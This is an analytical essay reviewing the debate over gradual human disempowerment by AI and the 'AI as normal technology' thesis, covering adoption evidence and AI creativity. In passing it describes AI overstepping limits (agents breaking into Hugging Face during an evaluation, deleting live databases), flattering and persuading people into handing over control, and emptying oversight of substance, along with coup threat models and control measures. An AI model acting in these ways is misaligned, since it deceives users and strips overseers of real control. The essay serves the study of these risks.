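*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares human investors to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats entered that period owning most of the capital and controlling politics, at a time when factories and railways needed huge investment, but within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force. Most of the growth came from new kinds of business, and most of the gains went to newcomers, many of whom started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. An aristocrat could not easily buy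 a share of every firm that had yet to be founded. He knew what a field would yield, so he could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent. But he did not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the difference. Beren expects AI systems to accumulate wealth through similar gaps in what human investors know.

Beren adds that keeping control of a growing economy is "essentially mathematically impossible" unless the existing owners capture all the new value, because even a 1% leak compounds. This is true eventually, but how long it takes depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose people start out owning everything and reinvest all their gains. Each time the economy doubles, a fixed fraction of the gains on human-owned capital goes to AI systems, which lose nothing to people in return. Each doubling then multiplies the human share by 1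 minus half that fraction.

| Share of human gains that leaks to AI systems | Human share after ten doublings | Doublings until the human share halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 138 |
| 10% | 60% | 14 |
| 50% | 6% | 2 to 3 |

With a 1% leak, the human share would not halve until the economy had grown by a factor of more than 10⁴¹. With a 50% leak, which Beren thinks is nearer the historical rate, people would lose most of their share within ten doublings, when the economy would be about a thousand times larger. If a government used Davidson's tax to take half of all AI systems' gains and give them to people, the human share would settle at about two-thirds, even with the 50% leak.

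Beren also concedes, in Davidson's favor, that people could be far richer than today while their share shrinks, and that there is little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that act for themselves when obedient ones are available. Independent systems would more likely come from mistakes, hostile designers, or owners gradually allowing more autonomy. Without such systems, any newcomers who displaced today's owners would be other people.

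Davidson answered the aristocratic comparison by saying that AI would do more for its clients than buy an index fund. It could look for promising young companies, as venture capitalists do now. One reply in the thread, written on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another participant pointed out that the law bars AI systems from these investments at least as firmly as it bars ordinary people, so the restriction gives some investors an advantage over others but gives AI none over humans.

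Kulveit's stronger objection is that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends completely on the state. The answer was that people who can work can recover from a theft because they still have their wages, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, and everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new political decision each year. This would help protect people from budget cuts, but not from a government that decided to take the money back.

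### Whether presidents and chief executives would stay in charge

Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if their AI did what they wanted. They could use it to find out where current policies were heading. They are few enough to negotiate, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach and keep agreements.

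Kulveit replied that holding an office is different from making its decisions. His example is HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a lot of say in what they collected and could spend the proceeds. Officials still act in the king's name, but he no longer has either power.

He expects something similar because the AI systems running an institution will probably serve the institution rather than the person at its head. He thinks that even now a few dozen people don't control a large state or company, since the person nominally in charge is often more like its servant. If the US government's AI systems served the government as a whole, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic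 into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the first of these outcomes and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. The first question is harder for Kulveit to answer, because a president who sees that her signature has become a formality has every reason to object. But she may not be able to do much if the AI drafts every option and forecasts every result, because she has to rely on the same system to support her objection. A predecessor's staff may also have spent years organizing the office around it.

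Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that honest advice from AI is the biggest reason for hope, but he gave two reasons why it might not be enough. Many people could see the First World War coming, and their efforts to prevent it contributed to it. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI that is fully on their side, because it could organise very effective protests. The state would then use the best systems while everyone else had what he calls "hobbled civilian versions". Another commenter on Davidson's post asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers even now, when better ones are available.

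People might also give up control knowingly. One of the paper's authors imagined someone accepting a deal to be "rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which the AI does as it pleases. Those who accept gain an advantage over those who refuse, which puts pressure on the others to accept too. Davidson answered that this scenario requires misaligned AI, because otherwise the person could hand control to a system that kept representing her interests. The author replied that such a system might exist but perform worse, and competition would then stop people from using it.

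How much this matters depends on whether making AI safe involves a one-time loss or a continuing one. An owner who gives up 5% of her wealth once to make her AI trustworthy keeps 95% of her position indefinitely. If she loses 5% of her position every year by using the safer AI, she has about 8% of it left after fifty years. Davidson expects something closer to the one-time loss. He argues that millions of AI systems could work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed, and that roughly aligned systems would help make their successors better aligned. Systems too badly aligned to help would probably pose the more familiar danger of seeking power. He therefore thinks AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for decades. Nobody has tested this, and Davidson acknowledges that alignment might become harder as AI systems and their work become more complex.

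By the end of the exchange, Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand decisions to misaligned AI. He thought this described the danger better than a story in which the economy, culture and the state weaken one another.

### How kings actually lost power

Duvenaud uses the monarchy to make the same point as the aristocracy. The king began with all the power and ended as a figurehead with very little room to act. One participant in the thread replied that the monarchy lost its power through open conflict, not a quiet drift. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne with more restrictions on it. James II defied Parliament again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted a much smaller role. The Crown lost its American colonies over unpopular taxes, and in France Louis XVI was executed. British monarchs gave up the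 rest of their powers peacefully only after all this, because they could see what might happen if they refused. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others, which is much closer to the older fear of an AI revolt.

The history supports the rejoinder, although it doesn't fully support Davidson's argument. Another participant noted that medieval kings had always depended on their lords. The royal court was useful because it settled disputes between powerful families, and a king who became unpopular enough with them could expect to lose his throne. So kings lost power to people they relied on, who had their own interests and could threaten force. Human owners and officials would rely on AI at least as heavily. Davidson says the danger lies in alignment, which concerns whether the AI would have its own interests and pursue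 them.

Aristocrats were also sometimes sincerely persuaded by what they read. Many of the best writers were commoners, and they argued for giving power to the people. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, though it might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered the nobility. No such writer was available then, but AI could supply one. The participant who raised the example thought that even if people who wanted humans to stay in control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that content might be as entertaining as the other 99%, and readers would choose the side they liked better.

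Davidson makes a related argument about culture in general. AI may produce most of it, but people with money will decide what to buy. Those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who flourish. Kulveit replied that this treats tastes as fixed when culture largely forms them. He claimed that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who earn money by posting, influence right-wing debate on US Twitter and even Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems making the content. Human ownership is poor protection if the owners are shareholders in a company that profits from whatever holds people's attention.

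Davidson makes the opposing case himself and takes it further than his critics did. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so honest AI becomes a minority product, and some developers stop offering it because it makes them look bad. People come to believe that AI deserves to pursue its own aims and that nobody should worry about what happens in twenty years, partly because these beliefs justify what they are already doing to get ahead. Davidson found this more convincing than he expected, but he still thought such a large change unlikely, because cultures often change radically when older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. One reply was that old people usually lose influence well before they die, when they stop working and lose touch with the institutions that shape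 opinion. The paper predicts that this will happen to nearly everyone.

### Power in a few hands

Davidson's defence applies to people who already have power or property. He says that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and that the economic argument points strongly towards concentration. If wages disappeared, everyone else would depend on those owners or on the state.

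AI advisers might preserve this inequality. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, so each person keeps roughly the share of wealth they held when human work stopped mattering. The gap could also keep widening. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, draws on the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributes this to their ability to hire better managers and their access to a wider range of investments. Cheap AI advice would reduce the advantage of having better managers, but not the advantage of having more investments to choose from.

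Political power could also become concentrated in fewer hands. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, observes that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants. In Duvenaud's example, if a man announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can telephone soldiers they know to find out whether it is true. If the army were made up of robots, only the few people who control the software would know, and they would not have to persuade anyone that they were legitimate. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but very serious risk of a radical concentration of the world economy that breaks democratic institutions. He thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

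Davidson finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing if it stops before it reaches the people at the top. In that version, markets and culture would push most people out while the owners of AI stayed in charge, without needing to plan it. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues likewise expected power to end up with a few humans, or with plainly misaligned AI, rather than with nobody. This is little comfort to most people, because citizens with no effective say in what firms and states do have lost as much influence under a few human owners as under none. But a few owners may be easier to bargain with, or to overthrow, than an economy that nobody directs.

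The two diagnoses also lead to different advice about timing. Davidson argues that people should prepare for a coup now because it may come too fast for anyone to respond, whereas work on a gradual loss can wait until the problem is better understood and AI can help. Duvenaud expects the gradual loss to come first and a coup to follow once much of the military runs on AI and citizens have little connection to the state. If Duvenaud is right, waiting to see how the gradual loss develops would use up the time available for preventing a coup.

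### Handing over on purpose

Davidson also objects that the paper treats every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If aligned AI judged better, letting it decide could get people more of what they want, just as a patient who wants to live is better off letting a surgeon direct the operation. He thinks refusing to let it decide could be a grave mistake, and compares human control in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

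Duvenaud partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that in a good future people would probably have handed over most decisions to AI. His condition is that people would say yes if the AI asked whether they approved of how it had been running things.

Approval of this kind only counts if the AI didn't produce it. A system that writes most of what people read could get their consent to almost anything, so people would need sources of information it does not control and the ability to refuse without being ruined. A company that hands its decisions to AI because its competitors already have has given little real consent, and its employees and neighbours have given even less.

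Reversing the decision takes more than a legal right to do so. Somebody has to be able to tell that the AI is deciding badly, and other people or systems have to be able to take over. Both become harder as the AI gets better. The ten-year-old in Davidson's comparison, for example, can't easily tell whether his guardian is wise or is quietly spending his inheritance. This is a reason to start by handing over decisions whose results people can check and undo, such as traffic-light timing, and to leave command of the army until last. Beren similarly considers AI agents that automate a business process or organise an event relatively safe, and would prevent only those that can pursue long-term aims, copy themselves and support themselves without human control.

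A more radical argument for handing over control does not depend on AI serving people. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* suggests that AI agents could deserve control of the future just as human children do. Anyone who agrees has much less reason to be troubled by a peaceful, gradual transfer. But parents have some influence over how their children turn out, whereas Duvenaud expects competition to select successors that value growth for its own sake, whatever the people who gave up control had hoped for.

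He also rejects the argument that the present generation would be wrong to fix its values for ever, just as earlier generations would have been. He says history looks like steady progress towards present values because people judge the past by those values, so the apparent progress gives them no reason to expect that they would like future values. Wiblin objected that this reasoning holds only if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If there are such facts, earlier generations may have been getting closer to them, as they did in science. Duvenaud replied that AI successors would still have to care about those facts, and that competition gives them no reason to.

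### Aligned with whom

Much of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. One definition is that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. Kulveit wrote that people could still gradually lose control to AI that meets this standard, and that the process might not end with a few of them in charge. He would accept Davidson's conclusion only if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson replied that even under the weaker standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

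An AI system that decides who receives disability payments could meet either standard. If it obeys its developer, a private company can change who gets paid. If it serves the ministry, it may reject valid claims to meet a spending target while the minister believes she is in charge. A system that served people at large would have to weigh the interests of claimants against those of taxpayers, and the two groups disagree. Someone would first have to decide how much each group counts, and Davidson's argument does not settle who.

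## The case that adoption is slow and people keep control

If a ministry never lets its AI system decide anything, it doesn't have to choose whom the system should serve. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, expect institutions to be slow to let AI make decisions wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and to keep control of the systems they adopt. They argued this in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and have since extended the argument in a newsletter of the same name.

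The word "normal" has caused some confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan told the interviewer Yascha Mounk that AI may prove as transformative as electricity. They deny only that AI is something like a separate species that will determine its own future. Their claim also does not depend on models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who found the thesis more convincing because of GPT-5 that they may have misunderstood it.

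They present the thesis as a description of current AI, a forecast and a recommendation, so evidence for one part may not support the others. For example, firms could control their AI systems today and lose that control later. The forecast describes what they consider the median outcome but gives no probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to take people out of decisions is especially strong, according to Scharre.

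### Why adoption might take decades

The 2025 essay distinguishes between invention (developing new AI methods, such as language models), innovation (turning those methods into products) and adoption (deciding to use those products). Different limits apply to the speed of each, so faster invention need not lead to faster adoption. A company can release a better language model overnight, but before using it a hospital still needs a product that works with its records, permission from its regulator, and staff who have changed their routines.

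Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes are serious. For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, they helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future actions or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked inputs. None used a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

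Their example of what can go wrong is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records this predicts sepsis very well, because the doctor has already diagnosed it, but it is useless for warning a doctor who hasn't. Errors like this are hard to catch in a complex model with many inputs.

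Both pieces of evidence also count against the thesis. Hospitals were already using Epic's tool when its failures came to light, so the danger had not prevented its adoption. The list of 50 shows that institutions used formulas for consequential judgements long before modern AI. A child protection agency that always follows a regression score when choosing which families to investigate has delegated as much as one that always follows a language model. The slow spread of new AI methods is therefore weak evidence that delegation spreads slowly.

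The argument from organisational change is stronger, because it applies even where mistakes do little harm. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. At first, factory owners replaced steam engines with electric ones and gained little. Productivity rose when they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers. In a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described this kind of adaptation as a separate, final stage. He expects it to take decades and said it had not really begun even in software engineering.

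Unlike electricity, AI could help speed up its own adoption. A generator could not help a factory owner redesign the factory, but an AI system could plan a new workflow, write the training material and convert the old records. That might shorten the delay considerably in an insurance office. It would do less for a new medicine, since clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, or for a change that requires a vote in parliament. The overall effect depends on how much of the delay is spent thinking rather than waiting for other people, which we can't determine from the history of electricity.

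Slow adoption would also only postpone the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. In the earlier illustration, 5% of the business that still had human approval dropped it each year through imitation alone, and half the market was without it in 13 years. At 2% a year, this would take 34 years. The extra two decades would be very useful to legislators, but Kulveit and colleagues already assume that disempowerment is gradual. The case therefore depends more on its other claim, that people keep control of the AI they adopt.

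### Control without approving every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence confuse capability with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI is another such tool. If capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control, people can intervene at either step. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to align them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capability to keep growing, but they want to stop it from turning into power.

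People can keep control more easily if they perform as well with AI as AI does alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this isn't possible in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Those predictions are specific enough to test, and if they prove wrong, it will be harder to argue that the person in charge contributes anything.

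Competition could still push owners and officials to hand power over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using, so market forces will be the main reason people stay in control. They argue that regulation should strengthen those forces and cover the cases where the market falls short.

What they mean by control is less demanding than it sounds. They reject the idea that a person should approve every decision, because in most cases the person becomes a rubber stamp or the organisation loses to a rival with a less safe system. That concedes much of what Kulveit and colleagues say about competition and human review. Instead, they recommend methods from engineering and computer security:

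- Audits check a system before it goes into use and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly.
- Circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a set limit, like those introduced for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010.
- Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires.
- Designers make important actions reversible wherever they can.

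A bank that worked this way might let software decide every loan. Its board would set the lending policy, auditors would examine a sample of refusals, and an automatic limit would stop all lending if losses rose too fast. The bank would be delegating decisions on a large scale, since no person would approve individual loans, but Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people still control the bank.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Whoever is in control must be able to change the goals, find out what is happening, decide on a response and carry it out. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals are close enough to theirs. Losing control at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. On this definition,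 the bank's board can give up control of individual loans and still control lending, provided it understands what the software is doing and can change it.

Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to particular people. The board may have kept its control while the loan officers lost theirs, as did the applicants who could once explain their circumstances to an officer. The board can therefore keep control even in the second degree of obsolescence, in which members of a profession keep their posts but no longer decide. The board's own control may also weaken over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current AI agents impede effective oversight and erode the skills it requires.

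### Whether markets reward control

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that companies benefit from keeping AI under control comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla's case is unresolved. They believe safety helped cause success, although four companies are a small sample. A regulator took away Cruise's licence, so this is also evidence about a regulated market.

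Narayanan and Kapoor's counterexample is social media. It is fairly clear which company's car hit someone, but it is extremely hard to show that a recommendation algorithm made a teenager depressed, so companies competed to make their feeds more absorbing and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Many decisions about individuals are probably more like social media. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects for a job usually never learns the reason, so the employer suffers little from the mistake and has little reason to look for it.

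Their position has shifted somewhat. In 2025 they predicted that market forces would be the main reason people moved into supervising AI. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan called a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. He said preventing it would take policy, politics and a lot of hard work. Davidson, by contrast, thinks an owner could let AI make every decision in her business and lose nothing that matters.

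In October, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argued in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that AI research devotes too much effort to fully automating human work and too little to helping people and AI work together. They blame the culture of computer science and, in part, economic incentives. They are writing about what researchers choose to build, not how a bank supervises its software. Still, if incentives already favour replacing people, it is harder to rely on them to keep people in charge. The later writings read more like proposals for keeping control than predictions that people will keep it.

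According to the 2025 essay, an AI system would have to behave well in less important settings before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. That is sensible, but it assumes that the earlier settings are contained, which the summer's security incidents also called into question. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation. Nobody had yet trusted these agents with important work. The test did reveal a fault before deployment, as the essay said it should, but it harmed another company in the process.

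### Software as the test case

Narayanan and Kapoor have tested their thesis in most detail on software engineering. AI is more advanced there than in other professions, adoption has been exceptionally fast, and few regulations restrict its use. If people keep control in software, it is probably not because the law requires it.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published in June 2026, divides the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering a result for which somebody is accountable. AI has compressed the second part, writing the code, but the article argues that better AI won't remove the other two. Coding was already only part of the job. A 2019 paper on developers at Microsoft summarised earlier studies that put coding at between 9% and 61% of working time, and Narayanan's own rough estimate is a third.

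The main evidence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code written but only 30% more releases of finished software. These figures measure output and don't directly show who made the decisions.

In the sandwich model, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes eight times faster and the rest stays the same, total output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/8). If *p* is one third, output should rise by 41%, reasonably close to 30%. But the published range for coding time allows anything from 9% to 114%, so almost any result would have fit the model. The calculation also treats lines of code as a measure of speed, which overstates the speed of agents that write long-winded programs.

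The study shows that something other than writing code holds back releases. That could be human judgement, slow testing, or customers who don't want a new version every week. Even if it is judgement, a better AI system might supply that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once AI can make a decision, every competitor has access to the same decision, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. They argue that people then move up to harder decisions, and never run out of them because software keeps getting more complex. This assumes that there will always be some decisions that people with AI make better than AI alone, which the other side denies.

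It also leaves open how many people will move up, because a profession can keep control of its work while most of its members lose any part in it. In the keynote, Narayanan compared the change to the shift from rowing boats to steering ships, which created dozens of specialised roles in navigation and control. But an ancient Greek warship carried about 170 oarsmen, and most of them would not have been needed in those roles.

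The case for keeping people in charge of delivering software depends on what they should allow AI to do, as well as on its limits. Narayanan and Kapoor say that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to ship important software without understanding it. If that changes, they write, people can still choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy, and liability law already does much of this. Without such rules, accountability would depend on how much a company feared losing customers.

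Engineers' experience so far suggests that staying in control is hard work. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI, has described being mentally exhausted by 11am from supervising agents. In SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions with coding agents, developers kept only 44% of the agents' code in the versions they saved. Code that people accepted with little or no supervision introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers volunteered to be recorded, so they may not be typical, but they were clearly rejecting or rewriting much of the agents' code.

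The GitHub figures show eight times as much code but only 1.3 times as many releases. If all that code were shipped, each release would contain about six times as much. Much of it evidently isn't shipped, but unless people discard nearly all the extra code, they have more to understand in each release before they can honestly take responsibility for it.

### Reliability

Firms may also hesitate to delegate because AI agents are less dependable than their test scores suggest. An agent that scores 70% might complete the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, in which case a firm could safely give it those 70. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would leave it about a 3% chance of completing ten in a row. Narayanan reported that his team found no distinction between these cases in any of the agent benchmarks it examined.

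Narayanan's team at Princeton measured reliability separately from accuracy, testing whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, knew when they had failed, and failed in ways that people could repair. Across roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties at once: being general-purpose, being automated, and doing high-stakes work.

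If this is right, firms have a commercial reason to keep people involved even without regulation or good intentions. That reason would last only as long as the gap does, and the models in the comparison predate the July 2026 keynote. Narayanan himself hopes reliability will keep improving. A firm might also accept an unreliable agent if its human employees are inconsistent too, or if somebody else bears the consequences of the failures.

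### What the adoption figures measure

Both sides cite adoption figures, but these measure different things. Some measure *use*, meaning that somebody ran the software or paid for it. Others measure *assistance*, in which AI produces work that a person can accept or reject. The argument about control is mostly about *delegation*, which neither kind of figure measures directly.

Two of the fastest-moving figures come from AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the share of the company's code that Claude writes, and Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of its researchers' daily spending on AI.

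| Figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI, August 2024 | 40% | use |
| Share of US work hours spent using it, August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% | use |
| Daily AI spending of the median OpenAI researcher, February to late August 2026 | from near $0 to about $600 | use |
| New code at the social media company Snap that AI generated, according to its chief executive, April 2026 | 65% | assistance |
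| Code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% | assistance |

The first two rows come from the same survey, which found that two in five adults had tried generative AI but most used it rarely. The 2025 essay cites it to show that a count of users can be misleading. The survey is more than two years old and predates the widespread use of coding agents, so it is poor evidence of how much people use AI now.

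Spending at OpenAI rose gradually to about $150 a day by June, then roughly quadrupled within weeks. Willison guesses that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast adoption, but OpenAI is an unusual workplace because its staff build the product and presumably have little trouble getting permission to use it. The spending figures also don't show how much research resulted or whether anyone followed the AI's advice.

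The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in little more than a year, much faster than electrification spread. But Anthropic and Snap reported their own figures. Anthropic sells the system whose success it is reporting, and Snap's chief executive gave his figure in the month he laid off about 1,000 people and cited AI as the main reason. People at these companies still supervise the work, choose what to build and can refuse code they don't like.

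Narayanan and Kapoor consider the share of AI-written code almost irrelevant to whether AI replaces workers. A typist might type every word of a novel without deciding anything in it, but a coding agent has more discretion. When a programmer asks for a login page, the agent may choose how long to store the password data and what to do after a failed attempt, and the programmer may never notice that it made these choices. The percentage of AI-written code can be the same whether the agent carried out a detailed plan or made most of the plan itself.

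The same ambiguity affects claims that AI is starting to lead research. An agent can run hundreds of experiments while a person chooses the question and judges the answer. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which presents early evidence from two case studies. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they test whether agents can do open-ended research, which figures for spending or AI's share of code don't measure.

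### Who is deciding

Executives' staffing decisions also provide indirect evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on software engineers cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide. Of these executives, 21% had made large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

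Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that AI is replacing far fewer people than one would think from the headlines. The evidence also supports the other side's point about imitation, since ten times as many executives had made large cuts because of what they expected AI to do as because of what they had seen it do. An analyst at the research firm Forrester said that nine out of ten companies preparing supposedly AI-driven layoffs had no mature application to do the work. Some of the professed belief in AI may be insincere, since 59% of US hiring managers in another survey admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

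Official filings point to a small effect so far. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause, and by late May 2026 only one, Nespresso, had said it was. Its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 workers. But a layoff count would not include the engineer in *Jacobin* who kept his job and lost his authority, or a manager who is still employed but approves whatever the software recommends.

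An official title can make an AI system appear to hold legal power that still belongs to a person. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. The decree appointing his government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella, so the legal power stayed with him. Diella only assists officials if they write the criteria, check its rankings and award the contracts themselves, but if they award every contract to whichever bidder it ranks first, it is making the decisions, although a person remains legally responsible.

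Narayanan and Kapoor call the inability to detect a rise in poorly supervised AI use for high-stakes tasks one of the most critical gaps in the data. They still doubt that such use is becoming normal, reasoning that stories about agents deleting a company's live database spread widely because such behaviour is unusual. That reasoning works for a deleted database, which people notice within minutes, but not for an unfairly rejected tenant or an overlooked patient, because those mistakes could be common without becoming news.

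A better survey would sample decisions, such as loans, job applications or benefit claims, instead of asking about software. Researchers could record whether a person approved each outcome before it took effect, how often that person changed the AI's recommendation, and who could have stopped the decision. Two banks that both say they use AI for every loan could differ on all three.

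## Whether AI can make creative judgements

Counting who makes each decision would show how far delegation has gone, but not whether AI makes those decisions well. The argument that AI could make people obsolete assumes that an organisation would prefer the system's choices to a person's. In creative work, it is easy to misjudge whether AI chooses well, because a system can produce good poems or proofs without having chosen what was worth writing or proving.

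The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and described three ways of having them. Combination joins familiar ideas that people don't usually put together, as a poetic image does. Exploration finds unnoticed possibilities within the rules of a style or theory. Transformation changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, and Arnold Schoenberg did it when he stopped writing music in a home key. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

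"Valuable" is the difficult word in Boden's definition. A program can check whether an idea is new by comparing it with a library, but value depends on who is judging and what they want. In *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998), Boden expected that it would be easier for AI to generate new ideas than to evaluate them.

To test whether AI can make creative judgements, we have to separate three tasks that one person often does together: setting the question, producing candidates and selecting among them. If a publisher asks for novels about dementia, the publisher sets the question, writers produce the manuscripts, and an editor selects one. Creative judgement covers setting the question and selecting, but most experiments on AI creativity have measured how well AI produces candidates.

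### Experiments from 2024 and 2025

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had GPT-3.5 imitate ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to living writers. They used the first poems the model produced, without picking out the best. Each of 1,634 people then read five real and five imitation poems and guessed which were which. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but gave lower ratings when told that a poem came from AI. That may affect what buyers would pay for human work.

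Few of these readers knew much about poetry. Porter and Machery suspect that the readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. Experienced editors might have preferred the human poems. The model also made no creative judgement in the sense used here, because the researchers chose the poets and the task.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in language processing to write research proposals, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A group of 79 researchers scored the proposals without knowing which were written by AI. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ones averaged 4.84.

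The system was much weaker at producing varied ideas and choosing between them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated per topic were distinct. When the researchers asked language models which proposals were better, the best model agreed with the human reviewers 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was hard for people too, as the human reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time.

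In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers asked 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned proposals. Each expert spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The first study had apparently measured how promising an idea sounded, and the models were better at producing ideas that sounded promising than at choosing ideas that worked.

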